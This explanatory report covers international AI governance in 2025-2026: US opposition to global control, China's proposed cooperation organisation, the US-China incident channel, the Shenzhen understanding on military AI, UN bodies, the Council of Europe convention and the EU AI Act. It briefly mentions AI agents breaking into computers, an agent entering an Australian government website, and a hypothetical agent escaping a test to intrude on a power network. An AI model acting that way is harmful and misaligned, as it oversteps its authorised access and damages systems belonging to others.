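The United States has openly refused global control of AI since 2025, mainly because its officials don't want international bodies to have authority over American developers. Trump also doubts that AI is as dangerous as its critics claim. China wants an international AI organisation but not a slowdown. Britain, India and Japan did not sign the September Call, and none seems to have said publicly why. No government has yet had to accept or reject a specific global control scheme, because no state appears to have proposed a treaty for one.

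### The American record from Paris to Shenzhen

In February 2025 about 60 countries and international organisations signed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. China, India and Japan signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, as Arends (2025) reports in *Hoe China en Amerika strijden om de wereldwijde AI-koppositie*, a Dutch article on the AI race between China and the United States. But he also said the world needed international regulatory regimes that encourage AI instead of strangling it.

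Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, went further that September, telling the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" and preferred cooperation between sovereign, like-minded nations. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that Washington still totally rejected global governance, arguing that AI could not lead to a better future under bureaucracies and central control. The United States nevertheless joined that summit's voluntary declaration.

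In September 2025, the day before Kratsios's Security Council speech, Trump proposed a form of international checking. He told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. The plan did not include any inspection of AI itself.

A year later, on 22 September 2026, Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026). The 37-minute speech also covered Iran, Ukraine and drug cartels, among other subjects. Trump said that the United States was far ahead of China and that he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution.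 But he also said "we have to be careful" and that American law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if needed, The Straits Times reports in *Trump at UN* (2026).

Trump repeated the refusal on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology almost completely good, but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. The official name covers all AI, though several outlets wrote "superintelligence" in their reports. Taken literally, his refusal applies to international rules for any AI, from spam filters to systems that might escape human control.

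Trump has also said that he does not "mind guardrails". The two positions are compatible if he means guardrails that American officials write, enforce and can remove. Fortune (2026) reported in July that his government had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended for several weeks to comply with export controls. Trump therefore seems to accept delays to AI models if the US government imposes them.

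### What is the "globalist scheme"?

Trump did not say whose scheme he was rejecting. The obvious candidate is the Call that Stubb and Støre had launched the day before, but its text does not match his description. The Call was not binding, created no agency and only asked UN members to explore an institution.

The word "control" means different things in the two texts. The Call's signatories want AI to "remain under human direction, oversight and control", meaning that people can direct the machines. Trump was talking about international officials directing what Americans build. His promise that law enforcement would step in suggests that he does not object to the first kind of control. Some coverage also made the Call sound stronger than it was. For example, the Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, described leaders urging "binding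 safety measures".

Trump may have been objecting to what the Call could lead to. Støre, like Stubb, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's history gives such an objection some support, because the non-proliferation treaty and later the Additional Protocol expanded what the agency could inspect. An AI institution that began by convening meetings could also gain more powers.

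A treaty binds only the countries that join it. The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but the United States has a veto there. Other countries therefore cannot place the American government under a global control scheme against its will. They can, however, put pressure on American companies, which have to follow a foreign market's rules to sell there. The EU already does this with its AI Act, and a group of countries could do the same without a UN institution.

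Trump had also used "globalist" this way in his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, when he attacked the "globalist concept of asking successful industrialized nations to inflict pain on themselves", as Barry reports in *Trump Calls Globalism a "Failed Experiment" in U.N. Address*. He was talking mainly about climate policy, but the same complaint would apply to limits on AI, because the United States has the most advanced AI industry and would have the most to give up. The 2026 speech also rejected global taxes and a global government, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). The "scheme" is probably a general label for arrangements like these, with the Call as its latest example.

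It is therefore hard to tell from the speech which of the Call's actual requests Washington would refuse. The White House accord he signed a week later includes external audits, much like the independent evaluation the Call asks of companies. But the Call also asks for much more openness between countries.

### China wants an organisation but no slowdown

China's official position on international institutions is nearly the opposite of the American one. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported talks within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's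 Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai.

None of this commits China to limiting its own models. An organisation could set rules, encourage cooperation and do a lot for countries that want access to AI, all without stopping a training run. The 2023 initiative says AI should always remain under human control, but it also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2026 Xi again said that no single country should dominate the technology, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

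That also helps explain why the *Global Times* attacked Amodei's proposed slowdown as a way to preserve American dominance. An objection in a state newspaper is not an official foreign ministry position, but this one is consistent with what Chinese leaders have been saying since 2023.

Arends thinks that Xi's appeal has little to do with ethics, and that he mainly wants to position himself as the world leader in AI and put pressure on the United States. This is a critic's reading of his motives, and Xi's own explanation is that everyone should benefit. Both could be true, since a government can gain influence by hosting an organisation that also does useful work. China did not sign the September Call, but that does not show that it objects to the contents. Two days later, it told the Security Council that it supported stronger international governance.

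### Britain, India and Japan did not sign

Leaders from 20 countries signed the Call at its launch. The other 173 UN members probably don't all oppose it. A government might want different wording, prefer another forum, need more time to consult its ministries or want to avoid annoying the US government. The President of Finland also left the statement open for other leaders to endorse.

France did not sign the September Call, but this did not mean it opposed the general idea. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which lists the September Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. The Paris Call's supporters promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

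In February 2025 a British government spokesperson said that Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement because it did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with harder questions about national security. The United States also refused to sign, but Vance warned about too much regulation at the same summit, so the two countries had nearly opposite complaints. Britain's explanation does not necessarily apply to the later September Call, which is more specific. At the Security Council, Britain supported stronger rules or frameworks. Støre wants Britain's coming G20 presidency to take a larger part, according to InfoCom.

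At the 2025 Paris summit, which he co-chaired, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for collective global efforts on governance and standards. He said that governance must also ensure access for everyone, especially in poorer countries. India's national AI guidelines, published that November, include the principle of "innovation over restraint". This suggests that India would resist a cap on training compute, particularly one imposed before Indian companies had caught up. It does not explain why India would refuse to explore an institution that might share expertise.

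Japan has promoted international cooperation on AI for longer than most countries. As president of the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its 2025 law on AI relies largely on companies' cooperation and includes no fines, because the government wants Japan to be an easy place to develop and use the technology. Japan evidently favors voluntary measures, but that doesn't explain why it would reject the Call, which is also voluntary.

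On 15 November all three joined the United States and six other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Joining the declaration did not necessarily mean siding with the United States against the Call, since Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both.

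### Reasons that governments state and reasons that others attribute to them

The public case against a global control scheme therefore comes mostly from the United States. The table separates officials' own statements from what others say for or about them.

| Reason | What officials say | What others say |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind a rival | Trump says whoever masters AI first wins | Commentators describe this as a common American belief |
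| Doubt that others would comply | Not a main theme of the American speeches | Supporters and opponents of a slowdown both raise it |
| Sovereignty and accountability | Trump and Kratsios both say it | Critics say that it leaves the companies unaccountable |
| Doubt that the risk is real | Trump calls the warnings a hoax | Some AI executives agree with him |
| Concentrated global power | Kratsios rejects central control, and Xi rejects domination by one country | Some investors and writers fear a permanent world government |
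| Commercial interest | Trump and Vance want to protect growth | Critics suspect that companies' profits shape policy |

### Falling behind China

If AI will determine which country is strongest, a country that pauses alone gives up the competition. Even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI is about to speed up its own development, because the leading country would pull further ahead every month. Arends also argues that freedom would be in danger if Chinese AI even came close to American AI, citing China's use of facial recognition to identify Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. People who do not admire American companies could still prefer an American lead for this reason.

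This is a good argument against a unilateral pause but a much weaker one against limits that both countries keep, because those would leave the United States ahead. If the United States leads "by a lot", as Trump says, a mutual freeze should appeal more to him than to Xi, and it is the Chinese side that complains about being frozen in second place. Fortune describes a similar reply from experts who want a deal with mutual limits and verification, like the nuclear arms treaties.

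A freeze is still a risk for the leader, because its rival could use the time to steal models or study published methods, and might resume from a stronger position. But the Call did not ask for a freeze. Reporting serious incidents to foreign governments would take an American company some staff time and might reveal a weakness, but neither would give China the lead.

### Would a rival comply?

A mutual limit only preserves the lead if both sides keep to it. Suppose that the United States is L months ahead when both countries stop, and that China secretly continues at a fraction c of its normal speed. After t months the American lead is

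$$L - ct$$

and it disappears when t reaches L/c. With a lead of nine months, a rival that cheated at full speed would catch up in nine months. One that managed only 10 per cent of its normal speed, because it had to hide in small data centres, would need 90 months, or seven and a half years.

The length of the agreement therefore matters as much as the quality of the inspections. Over two years, about the delay that Amodei thinks would be useful, cheating at 10 per cent would shorten the United States' lead by 2.4 months. Over the decades that some supporters of a halt have in mind, the same cheating, if undetected, would leave the United States far behind. A government could reasonably accept the short agreement and refuse the long one on the same evidence about verification.

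The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure a lead in AI to the nearest month. A few good ideas could help a cheating country more than a lot of computing power. China would have to make the same calculation about the United States, and because it would start from behind, any American cheating would widen the existing gap.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for pessimists about verification. People who want the option of a slowdown mostly share their worry about secret cheating. According to Fortune, the AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July asked for tools to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They disagree with the sceptics about what to do next. A government can refuse an agreement today because the tools are inadequate and still pay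 for research into better ones.

The United States once rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2025 Trump suggested that AI could make verification work. Biological weapons are at least as easy to hide as data centres, so a government that is optimistic about checking laboratories has little reason to say that data centres can't be checked.

### Sovereignty and officials nobody elected

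Trump told the UN to stop imposing the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected", according to The Straits Times. He was criticising the organisation in general, but this is also a serious objection to global control of AI. An authority that could stop a training run would make decisions about jobs, medicine and national defence. Americans who disliked those decisions could not vote its officials out, and Congress could not change the rules without the agreement of other countries.

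The objection is even stronger when a small country makes it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a voter in Kenya, which signed the September Call, would have less influence over the decisions than an American voter.

One reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise. The Permanent Court of International Justice said so in 1923, when it ruled that Germany had to keep the Kiel Canal open to other countries' ships, as it had agreed. An American treaty also needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which is more than most domestic laws need. The Senate approved a convention that let international inspectors work at American plants that were destroying chemical weapons. They did so until the last of the stockpile was gone in 2023, and few people thought the country had lost its independence.

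Governments can also leave international bodies and agreements they have joined. Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization on the first day of his second term, as The Republic's *The Latest* notes, and he has twice withdrawn it from the Paris climate agreement.

The accountability argument can also be made in favor of an international body. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, the people affected had no vote in California or Washington. An international body would give Australians a small say in decisions that affect them, and they now have almost none. If it is bad to be governed by people one can't vote out, somebody has to weigh the American loss of accountability against the Australian gain. Trump has no obligation to represent Australians, so he can refuse to weigh their gain without being inconsistent, but his reasons will not persuade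 the Australian government.

### Is the danger real?

Trump compared people who say AI will kill everyone to people who said global warming would do so within 12 years, and claimed they were the same people. This argument is poor as it stands. The 12-year figure probably comes from a 2018 report in which the UN's climate panel said emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. The panel did not predict that everyone would die by then, and 2030 is still in the future. Amodei and Altman, who run AI companies, also have little in common with the climate campaigners Trump seems to mean.

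There are better reasons to doubt the warnings. People have been predicting an intelligence explosion since 1965, and Good's guess about its timing was wrong. Executives who describe their products as dangerously powerful are also advertising them. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can break into computers, but not that they could overthrow a government. A president who accepted binding international limits every time experts warned of a disaster would needlessly give up many useful technologies.

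The strength of this case depends on what the doubters are being asked to accept. Suppose that sharing incident reports cost governments $50 million a year, and that a serious attack by AI agents would cause $100 billion in damage. The reports would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by

$$\frac{50 \text{ million}}{100 \text{ billion}} = 0.0005$$

or 0.05 percentage points. A slowdown that cost $500 billion could never be worth it for that reason alone, even if it made the attack impossible. It would need a much worse danger to justify it. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense therefore has a good reason to oppose a slowdown and hardly any reason to oppose incident reports.

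The organisers of the Call seem to have understood this. Stubb said neither he nor Støre takes an apocalyptic view of AI, according to InfoCom. He listed three worries: biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems that kill people. Trump himself treated such cyberattacks as a security problem in his June order on frontier models. He acknowledged some risk in his Shenzhen remark about "bad elements", but he disagrees with the organisers about how large the risk is and whether managing it requires other countries.

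### A global authority that nobody could remove

Some opponents fear an effective global authority more than an incompetent one. To stop people from secretly building advanced AI anywhere in the world, the authority might need to inspect private buildings, control the chip supply and track researchers. Whoever ran the authority could exempt their own projects. If they also had the best AI, they could use it to watch for opposition, and dissidents would have no rival country to flee to.

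Trump and Kratsios hint at this fear when they reject global government and "centralized control", respectively. The investor Peter Thiel, an early supporter of Vance's political career, has developed it further, arguing that fear of technologies such as AI could lead people to accept a world state in exchange for safety.

The usual answer to the fear that a global authority would become a permanent power is to give it a narrow job, divide its powers between rival states and let members leave. But if members can leave after a year's notice, a country close to building superintelligence can leave and finish it, and if they can't leave, the fear is justified. No design entirely removes this tension, and it gets worse as the limits on AI get stricter. It hardly arises for an institution that only publishes test results and calls meetings.

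Even without a global authority, a single company or country that got far ahead in AI could end up with more power than any treaty body, and nobody would have agreed to its rules. Xi's warning about domination by one country expresses this fear about the United States, and American officials have the same fear about China. Whether a global control scheme would make concentrated power more or less likely depends on how likely such a lead is, and there is no consensus on that.

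### Commercial interest

Three days before his 2026 speech to the UN, Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry over what he considers unjustified fears, Gulf News reports. He is open about his interest in the industry's growth. The strongest version of his argument is that this growth benefits everyone, since investment in AI pays for wages and research as well as enriching executives, and a delay could postpone new medicines. American officials also want to sell the technology abroad. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available, which in his view is usually American.

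A government that cares about the industry should also worry about accidents. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations. A catastrophic failure of an AI system in any country could similarly turn voters against companies that had nothing to do with it. Common safety standards might therefore protect the industry's profits. But if they were too slow or badly designed, they could harm the industry more than the accident would have, which is roughly what Vance fears about regulation.

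Critics suspect a less public-spirited motive, and Senator Mark Warner hinted at one when he complained about self-regulation. AI companies have access to Trump, but the largest do not all want what he wants. The day before the UN speech, OpenAI urged the United States to lead a global effort on safety standards, warning that a fragmented system might otherwise form around the country, according to Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*.

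OpenAI might have commercial reasons for this. Vance suggested in Paris that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules are meant to protect the public or the company. A firm with a large legal department can absorb the cost of international standards more easily than a start-up can. Nvidia, which sells chips to both kinds of firm, would lose business under any limit on training. Because these companies have conflicting interests, the industry's influence alone cannot explain why Washington refuses global control.

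## Which international arrangements have governments accepted?

Governments have agreed to talk about AI, study it together and, in some places, follow binding rules on how people sell and use it. They have not accepted any international limit on how large or capable a model may be. Even the United States, which rejects a "globalist scheme", has agreed with China to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

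### What the United States and China agreed in September

The United States and China had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Joe Biden (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when Trump visited China in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their officials discussed AI alongside trade in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to press for an incident channel.

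Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The two governments promised to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

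An incident channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose that an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials who found the intrusion might think the US government was behind it, and an early warning from Washington could persuade them otherwise. But a government that had launched a real attack could also call it an accident, so the warning would need to come with evidence. The best evidence might reveal details about the model that Washington would rather keep secret.

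Neither government has said which incidents it would report. It is also unclear what a notification would contain, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That standard would leave a lot to each side's judgment. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, did little economic damage but showed what a more capable swarm might do.

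Governments have written a more precise agreement of this kind before. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification, which the United States and China have both joined. A state must report an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and endanger another country. The report must include details such as the time and place of the accident and the likely spread of the material. An AI version could start by requiring states to report any AI agent that gets into a computer system abroad without permission, whatever damage it does.

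A channel also needs people who will answer it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a political crisis, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

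### What followed in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a broader agenda than the September agreement's. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list those subjects. As of 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue or said who would staff the channel.

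Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He also told a reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In September, by contrast, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails. But when NBC asked what the minimum guardrails would be, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report relaying Reuters.

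It is unclear whether this conversation was the exchange both governments had promised for November. As of early December, there was no public sign of a separate session, a list of reportable incidents or a working channel. Governments often keep such arrangements quiet, so the two sides may have made progress in private, but other states and the public cannot tell.

Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent sees no conflict between the two policies. He argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because they provide the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

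Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The summit will probably not produce a new institution, because the United States is the host and planned to press the other members not to create any AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants his country to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to act as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

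### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

The most specific and least well documented promise reported from Shenzhen concerns military decisions. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Xinhua's account of the meeting, which Rediff (2026) sets beside Bessent's, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. In the Chinese readout, as relayed by HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi makes the same general point without mentioning weapons or military decisions. This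 is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also adopted a joint declaration that day, whose reported subjects did not include AI.

Bessent's wording could support two quite different rules. A rule covering "any military decisions" could include a warship's automatic gun, which fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. A rule covering only "major military actions" would not include the gun, and it might let a general order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, because a human had launched the operation. Later in the same interview, Bessent used a version of the narrower rule, saying that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

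The choice between these rules has practical consequences for both countries. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. Faster decisions can reduce human approval to a formality, for example when someone has only four seconds to approve a strike. Liao agrees with the aim of the understanding but warns that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people.

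In an earlier understanding, reached in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither government could inspect the other's command systems, so that promise also rested on trust. But both leaders had put the same commitment on record, which makes it harder for a successor to deny that it was made. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but there is much less evidence of what the Chinese side accepted.

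### One agreement with two names

The White House published its account of the September agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
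| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Apart from the name, the only substantive difference is that an October meeting would have met the terms of the American text but not the Chinese one.

The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the wording, said China respects the American choice of term. This does not mean China has adopted the term, and Xinhua still reported Xi talking about "AI" in Shenzhen two months later.

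The two texts are good evidence that the new name mattered little in this negotiation. China got the agreement without adopting it, and the United States did not withdraw when the Chinese text left it out. Neither side seems to have given up anything substantial in return.

The talks between the United States and China are poor evidence about what would happen in a treaty with real obligations. The two countries can use different names for the talks because the talks commit them to so little that nothing depends on exactly which systems are covered. Neither text defines its term. If Congress narrowed SI to frontier systems, Beijing might expect to hear about an "AI incident" caused by a small hacking program that an American official did not consider an "SI incident". In a treaty that capped training, such a difference in definitions could determine whether a country had broken it.

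The United States and China have disagreed over differently worded texts before. In the English text of their 1979 agreement on diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses the verb *chengren*, which usually means "recognises". Both governments could sign, but they have argued ever since about what the United States accepted.

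The United States and China disagree more about the purpose of the talks than about their name. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the same dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and said that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar difference in the earlier talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a way to manage risks from the technology. China saw them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, and talks of that kind are the first that governments suspend when relations worsen.

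### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, without a vote. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a report every year. The panel's mandate requires the report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, which excludes the subject of the Shenzhen understanding.

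The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China and most American allies voted in favour. The other 72 UN members did not vote, so their views cannot be inferred from the result. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that governing AI was not a matter for the UN to dictate.

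The vote shows that American opposition extends well beyond a global control scheme, because the panel reviews published research and cannot stop a training run, enter a data centre or fine a company. The best defence of the American vote is that scientific findings can become a basis for rules, as the UN climate panel's reports have for climate agreements. But by rejecting the panel, the United States also gives up influence over its assessment, and two American scientists joined despite the vote.

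The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting for governments in which companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Under its mandate, the Geneva meeting results in a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. The co-chairs are later supposed to look for "common understandings" among governments and pass them to a wider UN review of digital policy. The Geneva meeting created no regulator, and in September the leaders who signed the Call were still asking UN members to explore creating an institution.

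These bodies mostly help countries that have no frontier developers, such as Kenya. The Dialogue includes them in discussions that the United States and China might otherwise hold alone, but neither body gives these countries any power over a developer in California.

### A convention that binds the states that ratify it

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written the first international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which states could sign from September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people must be able to challenge an AI system's decisions about them if those decisions significantly affect their rights.

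The United States helped negotiate the convention and signed it under Biden but has not ratified it, so its duties do not bind the United States. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed.

A state that ratifies the convention still has a lot of freedom. It must apply the rules to its own public authorities, but for private companies it can either apply the same rules or take other measures. The convention excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and largely exempts research on systems not yet released. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to the others, and there are no foreign inspectors. The convention requires states to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but a government could meet that duty by considering a ban and deciding against it.

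### The network of national institutes

Since 2024 several governments have also linked the institutes that test AI models for them in a network. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In joint tests, the members' institutes run similar evaluations on the same model and compare results. This is useful because two competent teams can reach different conclusions about a model just by wording their questions differently. Common methods would also make the companies' own warnings easier to compare.

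In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its American member, the AI Safety Institute, had already been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States stayed in the network while rejecting global governance, probably because sharing measurements leaves every decision to national governments. China is not a member, so the network gives the American and Chinese governments no assurance about each other's models.

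### Chinese and American offers of access

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by Chinese leaders. As proposed, the organisation would not limit AI training.

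A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at an AI conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). These partnerships do not necessarily make a country a member of the organisation, but they suggest that many governments want the access to AI technology that China is offering.

In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up scientific discovery and give researchers more access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Germany and Kazakhstan, which had already signed the September Call, were among them. Supporting both is consistent, because a government can want more AI for its scientists and more testing of frontier models.

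### How far the EU's law reaches

The EU's AI Act, which did not need agreement from the United States or China, sets the strictest rules that apply across borders. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, give the authorities technical documentation on request and, if its model presents a systemic risk, test the model and report incidents as the law requires.

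Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. No other arrangement described here gives officials from outside the United States such power over an American developer.

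The power depends on the company wanting European customers. A developer could respond to an order by leaving the EU market and continuing to improve the model in Texas. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would do little about an agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad before release. Countries outside the EU have no say in the rules, though they may benefit if a company uses the same safeguards everywhere.

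The table compares the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Does anyone check compliance? | Do the United States and China take part? | Does it limit the training of frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No, it is a political promise | No | Both | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | No, and no written text is public | No | Both, by Bessent's account | No |
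| UN scientific panel | No | It sets no duties to check | Scientists from both; the US government voted against the members | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | It sets no duties to check | Open to both | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify it | National oversight bodies, and reports to the other parties | The US has signed but not ratified; China has not signed | No |
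| Network of national institutes | No | No | The US only | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No known duty to restrain AI | No known inspections | China only | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for companies in the EU market | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | Neither government, but companies from both | No, though larger models bring extra duties |
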